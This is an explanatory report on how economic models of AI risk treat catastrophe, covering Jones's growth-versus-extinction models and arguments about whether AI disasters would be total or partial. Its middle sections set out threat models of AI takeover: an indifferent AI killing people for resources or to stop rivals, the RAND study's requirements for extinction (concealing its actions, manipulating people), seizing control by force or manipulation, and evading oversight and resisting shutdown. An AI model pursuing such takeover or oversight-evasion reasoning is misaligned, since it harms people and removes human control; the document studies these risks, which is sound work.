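# Extinction or a range of severities: how economic models of AI risk represent catastrophe

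## How do economic models weigh AI-driven growth against extinction?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might greatly speed up economic growth, because living standards rise largely because of new ideas, and a machine that can do research adds to the supply of researchers. AI might also cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses it to do harm, such as designing a virus, or because people build a system more capable than they are and lose control of it. In a small literature, economists put both possibilities into one model to study how much risk the growth is worth.

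In most of these models, either humanity survives and gets richer or everyone dies. The *binary extinction term* is the assumption that a catastrophe either does not happen or kills everyone. It leaves out *partial catastrophes*, disasters that kill many people or destroy much consumption but leave survivors.

The standard example comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, who circulated it as a working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, and published it in a journal a year later as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. Jones imagines a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who wants the highest expected welfare for everyone and controls whether society uses AI and for how long. Imagining such a planner shows which choice would be best given a set of values and facts, if someone could make it.

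### Putting consumption and death on one scale

To compare a richer life with no life at all, the planner needs a common scale. That scale is *utility*, a number for how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Jones uses a form common in macroeconomics, called constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−gamma) / (1−gamma), or u(c) = ū + log c when gamma = 1

Here c is a person's annual consumption, ū is a constant, and gamma is the *risk aversion coefficient*, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The next dollar is worth c^(−gamma), so doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half when gamma is 1, a quarter when gamma is 2, and an eighth when gamma is 3. Gamma also measures aversion to gambling, because someone for whom extra money quickly loses value has little reason to risk what they have to get more.

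Utility has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. If gamma = 2, for example, the formula becomes u(c) = ū − 1/c, so utility approaches ū as consumption grows but never exceeds it. With log utility (gamma = 1), there is no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

The constant ū also determines how good life is compared with death. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and −1/c is negative however rich a person is, so without a positive ū everyone in the model would be better off dead. The size of ū cannot be derived from theory, so it has to be estimated from how people behave.

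Jones derives the value of a year of life from the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. The US government generally uses $10 million when it writes safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one death is worth $100,000 (Gilson, 2026), but the $10 million is not a price people would accept for certain death. Jones spreads it over the 40 years or so that a 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times annual consumption per person in the United States, which is about $40,000.

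In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The numerator is the utility of living the year. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, turns it into dollars, and dividing by c turns the dollars into years of consumption. With today's US consumption set to 1, v(1) = 6, which gives ū = 6 for log utility, 7 for gamma = 2 and 6.5 for gamma = 3.

When gamma = 2, the average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so unlimited wealth could add only one unit, while death would take away six. Most of the caution in Jones's results comes from this comparison.

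### How long to keep the AI running

In Jones's first model the planner chooses a number of years, T, for which to run an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g. Each year carries a *hazard rate* δ, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(−δT). A hazard of 1 percent for 40 years leaves a survival probability of e^(−0.4), about 67 percent, and not the 60 percent one would get by subtracting 1 percent forty times. (The yearly risk only applies if the world is still there.)

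The model is static in a slightly odd way. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. So T is better read as how intensively society uses AI than as time on a calendar. Later years count for less than earlier ones, a practice called *discounting*, and with a discount rate of ρ a year an endless constant stream of utility is worth 1/ρ times its annual amount. With N people, expected welfare is

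e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption before AI.

Now suppose the planner considers running the AI a little longer. Per unit of extra time, each person's consumption rises by g·c, which is worth g·c·u′(c) in utility. The cost is an extra probability δ of losing everything, or δ·u(c) per person. The planner should continue as long as

δ · u(c) < g · c · u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ·c·u′(c) gives v(c) < g/δ. This is Jones's rule, under which the planner keeps using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. The planner eventually stops because v(c) rises as people get richer. Another 10 percent of consumption matters less to them, and they have a better life to lose.

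N and ρ have both dropped out, as Jones pointed out in his 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton series. A larger population increases the number of people who could die and the number who could get rich in the same proportion. Similarly, a planner who cares more about the distant future is no more careful in this model, because future generations would also share in the wealth if humanity survives.

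Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up". At a 1 percent hazard, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is one in three. With gamma = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. With gamma = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 percent chance.

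At a 2 percent hazard, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, which is more than g/δ, so the planner never turns the AI on, whichever of the three values gamma takes.

A rise of one percentage point in the hazard, which nobody knows, can cut the time the planner runs the AI from 40 years to none. This happens because the planner starts only if g > 6δ, where g is the growth rate and δ is the hazard. At 10 percent growth, the hazard must be below about 1.67 percent. Risk aversion, gamma, doesn't affect this threshold, because Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth 6 today whatever gamma is. Gamma only affects how long the planner keeps the AI running after starting it, but that effect is very large.

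The inequality also implies a minimum growth rate. At a 1 percent hazard, growth of 6 percent a year (three times the historical rate) is slightly too low to justify starting. Jones says he gives AI the benefit of the doubt by assuming 10 percent growth, and his later work gives a reason to expect less, at least early on. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do are weak links that limit the gains from those it can do, so the large gains come only when nearly all the weak links are gone. Harm could come sooner, since an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might already help someone break into a bank's systems or a virology lab. A lower g with the same δ makes starting harder to justify.

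People also differ in what they stand to gain. With gamma = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, so a planner acting for such people would go ahead with AI at any hazard below 4 percent. For someone who consumes twice the average, the figure is 13 years, and even a 1 percent hazard is too high. Jones draws a similar conclusion about poor countries in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where he also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He offers none of these figures as a prediction or a recommendation.

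### A single gamble

The first model is a limited guide to the real choice because it needs a yearly hazard and compares AI with an economy that does not grow at all. Jones's second model avoids both problems. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time probability p that everyone dies immediately. (Jones reuses the symbol δ for this probability, but this report uses p to distinguish it from the yearly hazard.) The planner now chooses only whether to adopt the AI, not how long to run it.

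Welfare is now the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date. People are born at rate b and die at rate m, so the population grows at b − m, and the rate at which the planner in effect discounts the future is r = ρ − b + m. Deaths raise this rate because they leave fewer people around later to enjoy anything. With c₀ set to 1 and gamma above 1, Jones's integral comes to

U(g, m) = N₀ · [ ū/r − 1 / ((gamma−1) · (r + (gamma−1)·g)) ]

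where N₀ is the starting population. The first part is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the utility ceiling from the first day. The second part is a deduction for the time spent below the ceiling, and faster growth makes the deduction smaller.

The planner adopts AI if

U(g₀, m₀) < (1 − p) · U(g_AI, m_AI)

with the subscript 0 for the world without AI. Setting the two sides equal gives the *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the model still recommends using AI:

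p* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_AI, m_AI)

For gamma = 2, Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and mortality at 1 percent, so r is 2 percent. Per person, the first part of U is 7/0.02 = 350. The deduction is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, with AI, which leaves 325 and 342 respectively. The ratio of 325 to 342 is 0.951, so the cutoff is 1 − 0.951, or 4.9 percent.

This is why even a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, changes so little. It removes the deduction entirely and raises welfare to 350, compared with 325 under ordinary 2 percent growth. The cutoff rises to 7.1 percent. These are all the cutoffs Jones reports, in percent:

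| gamma | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

The top row is close to log utility. If gamma is 1 or lower, the cutoff for a singularity is 100 percent, meaning the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction because the infinite gain outweighs any possible loss. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as support for the usual practice of assuming gamma above 1. That seems reasonable, although it means choosing a utility function partly by whether its implications are acceptable. It also leaves a wide range of acceptable risks. Raising gamma from 1.01 to 3, with everything else the same, lowers the acceptable risk of killing everyone from about one in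 three to about one in fifty.

### Trading lives for lives

The extinction-risk cutoffs in the table rise sharply when AI also halves mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. With gamma = 2 the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent, and with gamma = 3 from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones reasons that an AI able to deliver 10 percent growth would probably find cures for cancer and heart disease too. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. The starting figure is well above real life expectancy because the model uses a round 1 percent death rate.

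Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds little utility at American levels of wealth, where the utility function is nearly flat, but each extra year of life brings the full utility of being alive, which is also what extinction would take away. In the first model the equivalence is exact. If people die at an ordinary rate m and the world ends at rate δ, the chance that any one person survives T years is e^(−(δ+m)T). Only the sum of the two rates matters, so it makes no difference to that person whether the risk of death comes from cancer or AI. The summary of the Markus' Academy lecture describes the tradeoff as "lives vs lives" in place of "lives vs consumption".

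In the equation for U, halving mortality lowers r from 2 to 1.5 percent, which for gamma = 2 raises the first part of U from 350 to 467, a gain of a third. No change in consumption could raise U by nearly as much. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be about 26 percent, so nearly all of the 29 percent cutoff comes from longer lives rather than from the 10 percent growth.

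Some of that gain, though, comes from having more people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every added person. Jones raises this concern and responds with a simpler world in which N people are born each year and each lives LE years. Without discounting, welfare there is (1 − p) · N · LE · u(c), and a planner would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to double LE. This removes the permanently faster population growth but not the extra people, because doubling LE still doubles the number alive at any time.

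The discount rate had no effect in the first model, but here it matters a lot, and the direction of its effect depends on mortality. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which gives the future far more weight. For a singularity with gamma = 2 and unchanged mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, as one might expect when there is more future to lose. With mortality halved, it rises from 30 to 91 percent. The effective discount rate is then 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it, so the future with AI gets about eleven times as much weight. The 91 percent figure is hard to take as advice because it mostly reflects the ratio of two very small numbers, and a slightly different choice of ρ − b would change it greatly.

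### Where the extinction term enters

The adoption condition has (1 − p) · U(g_AI, m_AI) on its right-hand side. Written out in full, the expected welfare from adopting AI is

(1 − p) · U(g_AI, m_AI) + p · 0

and the second term disappears because it is zero. In the first model the factor e^(−δT) does the same work. It multiplies all future welfare, so that whatever the catastrophe leaves behind has a value of nothing.

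The zero comes from two assumptions. The first, that being dead has a utility of zero, is a harmless choice of where to start the scale. The second, that the catastrophe kills everyone and nobody comes after them, is a claim about the world. Markus Brunnermeier, who introduced Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy, described an existential risk as the opposite of resilience, a shock that one cannot come back from. Apart from ordinary deaths, this is the only kind of shock in either model. Both models have a parameter for how likely the catastrophe is, but not for how bad it is.

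Jones comes close to the issue in his closing paragraph, on what his analysis omits. He writes that his planner treats "10% of the population dies each period" as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of human extinction, because each individual has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. But he notes that "many people have the instinct that these two risks should not be symmetric", and that respecting this instinct could make the cutoffs more conservative.

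The equivalence follows from the formula for U, which is proportional to the starting population N₀. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity on the first day and leaves growth, the birth rate and mortality unchanged for the survivors, welfare is 0.9 · U. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies also gives an expected welfare of 0.9 · U. In a world of eight billion people, the planner is therefore indifferent between the certain death of 800 million and a 10 percent chance of losing all eight billion.

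So Jones's framework implicitly puts a price on a partial catastrophe, at least one that kills people without damaging the economy. But it doesn't include such a catastrophe among the things AI might do. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whom Jones cites, had already used the value of a statistical life to study the gains from avoiding catastrophes. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same measure to work out a budget for prevention.

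Models from 2026 describe the probability of catastrophe in more detail than earlier models did, but they still include only a single catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. A regulator wants to promise a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on how long development may fall behind. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

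The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ is the speed at which capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The function h gives the danger of having a model of that capability in the world at all, and k gives the danger of each step to a stronger one. This is a real advance on a constant δ. It allows one to ask, for instance, whether slowing down helps. (With no safety research to show for the delay, it can make things worse, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.) Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

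In Gan's numerical scenario, that probability is 75 percent if the laboratory develops AI at full speed. This figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. The probability falls to 8 percent if the laboratory first spends a year on safety research alone and then develops AI at the original pace, with all its spare computing power still going to safety. The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is just productive enough for this plan to fulfil both promises.

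These results concern only how likely the loss of control is. Gan reports the risk alongside what customers lose from the delay and does not convert one into the other, so the model assigns no size to the catastrophe, whereas Jones treats it as a total loss. Severity is not among the six limitations Gan names, which include the treatment of computing power, enforcement and racing. The 75 percent would be the same whether losing control meant that everyone died or that most people lived on with no say over their future. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which studies how competition between firms changes the danger, also states its results in terms of one "doom risk".

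## Are AI catastrophes likely to be all or nothing?

Catastrophes can come in many sizes, but a binary extinction term could still be a good approximation. That depends on the *severity distribution*, the probabilities of catastrophes of different sizes, given that one occurs. Jones's models lose little by leaving out intermediate outcomes if AI failures nearly always either do little harm or kill everyone, but they miss much of the risk if many failures would kill a tenth or half of humanity.

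The upper end of the scale needs a definition because "the end of humanity" can mean several things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. *Human extinction* means no member of Homo sapiens is left alive. *Irreversible civilisational collapse* means people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. *Permanent human disempowerment* means people have lost all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it, even if they live in comfort. A mortality scale cannot represent permanent disempowerment without deaths, however bad it is.

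Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that predicting extinction takes more evidence than showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would intervene in time and why no group anywhere would survive and adapt.

### The argument for two peaks

The case for two peaks comes mainly from people who worry about an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize power from humanity and keep it. Two of its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion. Soares (2023) set out the core of the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?*.

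Soares imagines an AI that is far more capable than people and whose goals give no weight to whether people live. Whatever such an AI aims at, it can do more of it with more energy and material. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Even an AI that had no use for human bodies would kill people by capturing the sun's output, because the Earth would then freeze.

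Soares argues that an indifferent AI has a reason to harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses. The rest of space is vastly larger than the Earth, but in his view this would not lead the AI to leave the Earth alone, because it can harvest both.

A powerful AI would also have to worry about rivals, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent this. So a hostile AI would keep killing people until no one could challenge it, even if it had already won a war or taken what it needed.

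This gives the AI a reason to ensure that no one can build a rival, which doesn't require killing everyone. A few thousand people in the far north without electricity or computer chips would pose no such threat. The case for literal extinction also needs either the resource argument or the assumption that killing the last survivors takes less effort than monitoring them.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) argues that once an AI is in control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. Unlike an epidemic or a war, a takeover by an AI that nobody can remove has no stopping point, so the death of half of humanity would be a stage on the way to extinction and not the final outcome.

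The lower peak comes from the claim that people would stop a less capable AI before it did much damage. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning for long periods on their own, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. On this view, people would notice what an AI without these abilities was doing and switch it off, so failures are containable up to some level of capability and total above it.

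Soares is more guarded about extinction than the title of the later book suggests. In the discussion below his essay, he explains that he is only describing what an indifferent AI would do. He also believes that a powerful AI would be indifferent, but treats that as a separate claim. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as fully solving *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. But he says he is not highly confident that humanity gets nothing, and he allows that a few people might end up in something like an alien zoo.

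This reasoning applies only to takeovers, not to a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon or to two countries that blunder into a war because of AI. It is also much stronger if the loss of control is sudden. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If capabilities instead rise gradually across many competing systems, some AIs could for years be strong enough to kill millions of people but too weak to win. One commenter on the essay points out that a weaker AI might well try to eradicate humanity and fail before an unstoppable one exists. Such a failed attempt could still do great harm. Axios already reports cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, at a level of capability that experts consider far too low for a takeover.

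The point about time holds up better, because even if people lose control over several decades, the AIs that end up in charge still have as long as they like. So a gradual loss of control weakens the case for the lower peak more than the case for the upper one.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, engineered disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

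The RAND team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Even a war that used every nuclear weapon in the world would most likely leave survivors. An engineered pandemic was a plausible extinction threat, but communities would isolate themselves, and extinction would then require something that could reach them. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, although deliberate and extreme manipulation of the atmosphere could in principle make the planet uninhabitable. The team acknowledged that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

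Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Killing the last hundredth of a percent is therefore a separate task from killing everyone else, and it may need different methods. (How much the survivors could rebuild is a different matter again.)

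The team identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without people to maintain it. Vermeer says that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

This argument for a wide middle is stronger than it may look, because it applies to every kind of AI catastrophe, not just takeovers, and does not depend on how quickly people lose control. If extinction takes deliberate effort, accidents will generally stop short of it, and so will wars and attacks whose perpetrators want something else. A country that goes to war usually wants to win and survive. The need for human maintainers also limits the damage, at least for now, because an AI that runs on power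 stations and data centres staffed by people would disable itself if it killed too many of them.

The same study gives a reason to think that a disaster could lead to extinction later even if it left a viable number of survivors and no one hunted them down. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's warning that a much smaller population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe." The team also notes that an attacker could combine several methods, so that no single method would need to kill as many people. Both points shift some probability from killing nearly everyone to killing everyone, but they have little effect on the chance of a disaster that kills 5 or 20 percent of people.

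The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question, partly because a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. That objection seems fair but hard to act on, since no study could examine methods that nobody has thought of.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* mainly objects that conquerors seldom win by killing all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI could likewise take control by showing enough force, or with very little force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to do its work. Once in control, it could take as long as it needed to kill everyone. The obstacles to extinction that RAND describes mostly depend on people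 still being able to hide, resist and cut off the electricity, so they would matter much less after a surrender.

I find this persuasive as a criticism of RAND's reassurance, but the Rotterdam example suggests that a takeover need not kill many people. A hostile power took over a country, and nearly all the inhabitants survived the takeover. The Observatory itself says that extinction would follow "if desired". So a successful takeover could kill very few people or everyone, depending on what the AI wanted once it had won, a question the RAND team chose not to study.

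### Whether an AI in control would leave survivors

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if misaligned AI took over, about 50 percent of people now living would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be around 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Those figures depend on how he defines his terms. In a takeover, AIs seize effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions and under no other human group's control. Buying that power from people, in deals the AIs largely keep, does not count. Death includes changing people without their informed consent, either so drastically that they become someone very different or in a way they would consider as bad as dying. Extinction means that every human dies, in this sense, because of the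 takeover and within 300 years of it. That window covers much, but not all, of the slow killing that worries the Existential Risk Observatory.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that wrecked the Earth. But he thinks a tiny motive could be enough to prevent this. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would probably reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. The AIs might not preserve much else, and the survivors could be living in shelters on a ruined planet.

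Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in 2023 in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He suspected that most minds have messy preferences of this kind. That guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from human minds, and an AI's goals would form differently.

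An AI might care slightly about people because of preferences it picked up in training. Others, such as aliens it meets later, might also offer it something in return for keeping people alive. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs, or neglects such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. A stronger motive, which he thinks is about 30 percent likely, improves the odds a little.

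Industrial expansion is only one of three ways in which he expects people to die:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die, including the extinction cases; about 30% of people die in expectation |
| AI that actively wants to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

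If the causes are independent, the probability that a takeover leads to extinction is about 22 percent, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects around 35 percent of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so he expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average.

On Greenblatt's figures, about half of the expected deaths come from takeovers that leave survivors. If either everyone or no one died, an average death toll of 50 percent would require a 50 percent chance of extinction, twice what he estimates. His notes don't specify how deaths are distributed across the takeovers that leave survivors. He thinks the seizure of power could kill most people or almost no one, so there may be more than one peak even among these cases.

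The result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that if people had managed to train an AI to care about them in the right way, it probably would not have taken over in the first place. Changing 85 percent to 12 percent alone cuts the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from about 70 percent to about 10 percent. Mass death then becomes the normal result of a takeover, much as Soares expects. The two sides can therefore agree about almost everything else, including how little an AI would give up by sparing people, and still disagree about the shape of the distribution because of this one number.

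Even if sparing people takes few resources, the AIs must also have time to do it. Christiano thinks that war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to an AI society as a whole, but it could make one side lose the war. Greenblatt likewise expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people while taking over, because they cannot be confident of winning otherwise, and he notes that failed attempts could kill many more. On the other hand, an AI that still needed human allies might have a reason to kill fewer. A gradual takeover by several moderately capable AIs might therefore kill more people than a sudden one by a single superintelligence, though not necessarily everyone.

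Another commenter on Soares's essay estimated the chances of different levels of severity. The commenter first gave a takeover a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people, and in those cases a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. The commenter later lowered the chance of more than 99 percent dying to 20 percent and put the chance of more than half dying at 40 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance that a takeover kills between half and 99 percent of people. Such a large revision suggests that the exact figures are unreliable.

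Greenblatt doubts that any of this should change what people do about AI. Even if humanity survives a takeover, it loses power and probably most of what the future could have held. Another commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Jones's model is closer to the commenter's view, since its objective includes people's lives and consumption but has no separate term for who is in charge.

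### Catastrophes without a takeover

In 2023 Christiano also published guesses that covered more than takeovers. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with 15 percent for systems that people build and 7 percent for smarter systems that those AIs build later. He gave a 20 percent probability that more than half of humanity would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeovers accounted for 11 of those 20 percentage points. The other 9 came from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism, either directly because of AI or during the rapid change that followed it.

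Christiano warned that his numbers varied from day to day and were good to only half a significant figure. They are also three years old, so they are more useful as a record of how one researcher divided up the risk than as a current forecast. In that division, nearly half of the probability of mass death came from events to which the argument about a hostile superintelligence does not apply.

However, he gave little weight in those cases to disasters short of extinction. When he added up the ways humanity might irreversibly ruin its future (46 percent in total), he treated the 9 percent as if it were all extinction. He later said this was imprecise and that he was unsure of his exact view. If RAND is right that extinction requires someone to aim for it, much of the 9 percent should instead be disasters with survivors.

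The RAND team did take some of those disasters seriously. As the Existential Risk Observatory points out, the full report treats it as plausible that various human actors could one day attack with a new pathogen. It also identifies serious risks that AI could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons by deceiving the people in charge of them. Either could kill an enormous number of people, even if the species survives.

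Catastrophe could also come through infrastructure failures. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how essential institutions might come to depend on the same AI models, so that one fault appears in many places at once. For this to end in extinction or permanent collapse, the fault would have to cause serious harm in the real world, the harm would have to spread, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and preservation and recovery would then have to fail too. The sequence can stop at many points, several of which are partial catastrophes.

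The steps are not independent, though. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. If a disaster destroys them, the later safeguards become weaker when people need them most. This makes the worst outcomes more likely than multiplying separate probabilities of failure would suggest.

Slow change does not guarantee a moderate outcome either. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" view of AI risk, which centres on a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. As The Debrief explains, in the accumulative view smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society's resilience until some critical event causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to consider this less likely than the decisive kind. In her scenario, deaths might stay low for years and then rise sharply, even though no AI had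 tried to take over.

How rare intermediate catastrophes look also depends on the death toll at which one starts counting. One response to Greenblatt's notes put a 29 percent probability on extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity living in zoo-like conditions, 8 percent on superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent on it killing fewer than 1 percent. The 63 percent includes every future in which nothing goes wrong, which a severity distribution leaves out because it assumes a catastrophe has happened. It can also include disasters that kill tens of millions, since 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million. Without the 63 percent, extinction and near-extinction have 29 percent and intermediate catastrophes have 8 percent, to which one would have to add the probability of any disaster that kills millions but less than 1 percent of humanity.

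## Does adding partial catastrophes raise or lower the risk worth taking?

Adding partial catastrophes to a model raises the risk of catastrophe a planner can accept if they replace extinctions, and lowers it if they come on top of extinctions. Both results follow from a small change to Jones's second model, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a one-time probability p of killing everyone at once. Jones does not make this change, so the rule below is derived from his model but is not one of his results.

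### A limit on expected loss

Let L be the *loss share* of a catastrophe, the fraction of welfare in the successful AI future that the catastrophe destroys. Extinction has a loss share of 1. A catastrophe with a loss share of 0.3 leaves 70 percent of that welfare. Catastrophes differ in size, so write L̄ for the average loss share across the severity distribution. If U_AI is welfare in the successful AI future, the expected welfare from adopting AI is

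(1 − p) · U_AI + p · (1 − L̄) · U_AI = (1 − p · L̄) · U_AI

The planner adopts AI if this is at least U₀, the welfare of a world without it. Rearranging gives

p · L̄ ≤ 1 − U₀/U_AI = p*

The right-hand side is Jones's old risk cutoff, which is 4.9 percent when gamma is 2 and AI leaves mortality unchanged. So the cutoff limits the expected loss, and it limits the chance of catastrophe only if every catastrophe is an extinction.

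A world that never adopts AI has 95.1 percent of the welfare of the successful AI future, so giving up AI guarantees a loss of 4.9 percent of that welfare. The planner compares this loss with the expected loss from adopting it.

Suppose the planner assumes that any AI catastrophe would kill everyone, then learns that such catastrophes would destroy 30 percent of welfare on average but are just as likely as before. The highest chance of catastrophe the planner will tolerate rises from 4.9 percent to 4.9/0.3, or about 16 percent.

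If the planner instead estimated only the chance of extinction, and then discovers a separate 10 percent chance of a partial catastrophe with a loss share of 30 percent, the expected loss rises by 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percentage points. The highest extinction risk worth taking is then only 1.9 percent.

The planner's decision therefore depends on what a quoted probability covers. If a forecaster's 10 percent refers to all AI catastrophes, and their average loss share is 30 percent, the expected loss is 3 percent and the planner goes ahead. If the 10 percent refers to extinction alone, the planner refuses, regardless of the risk of partial catastrophes.

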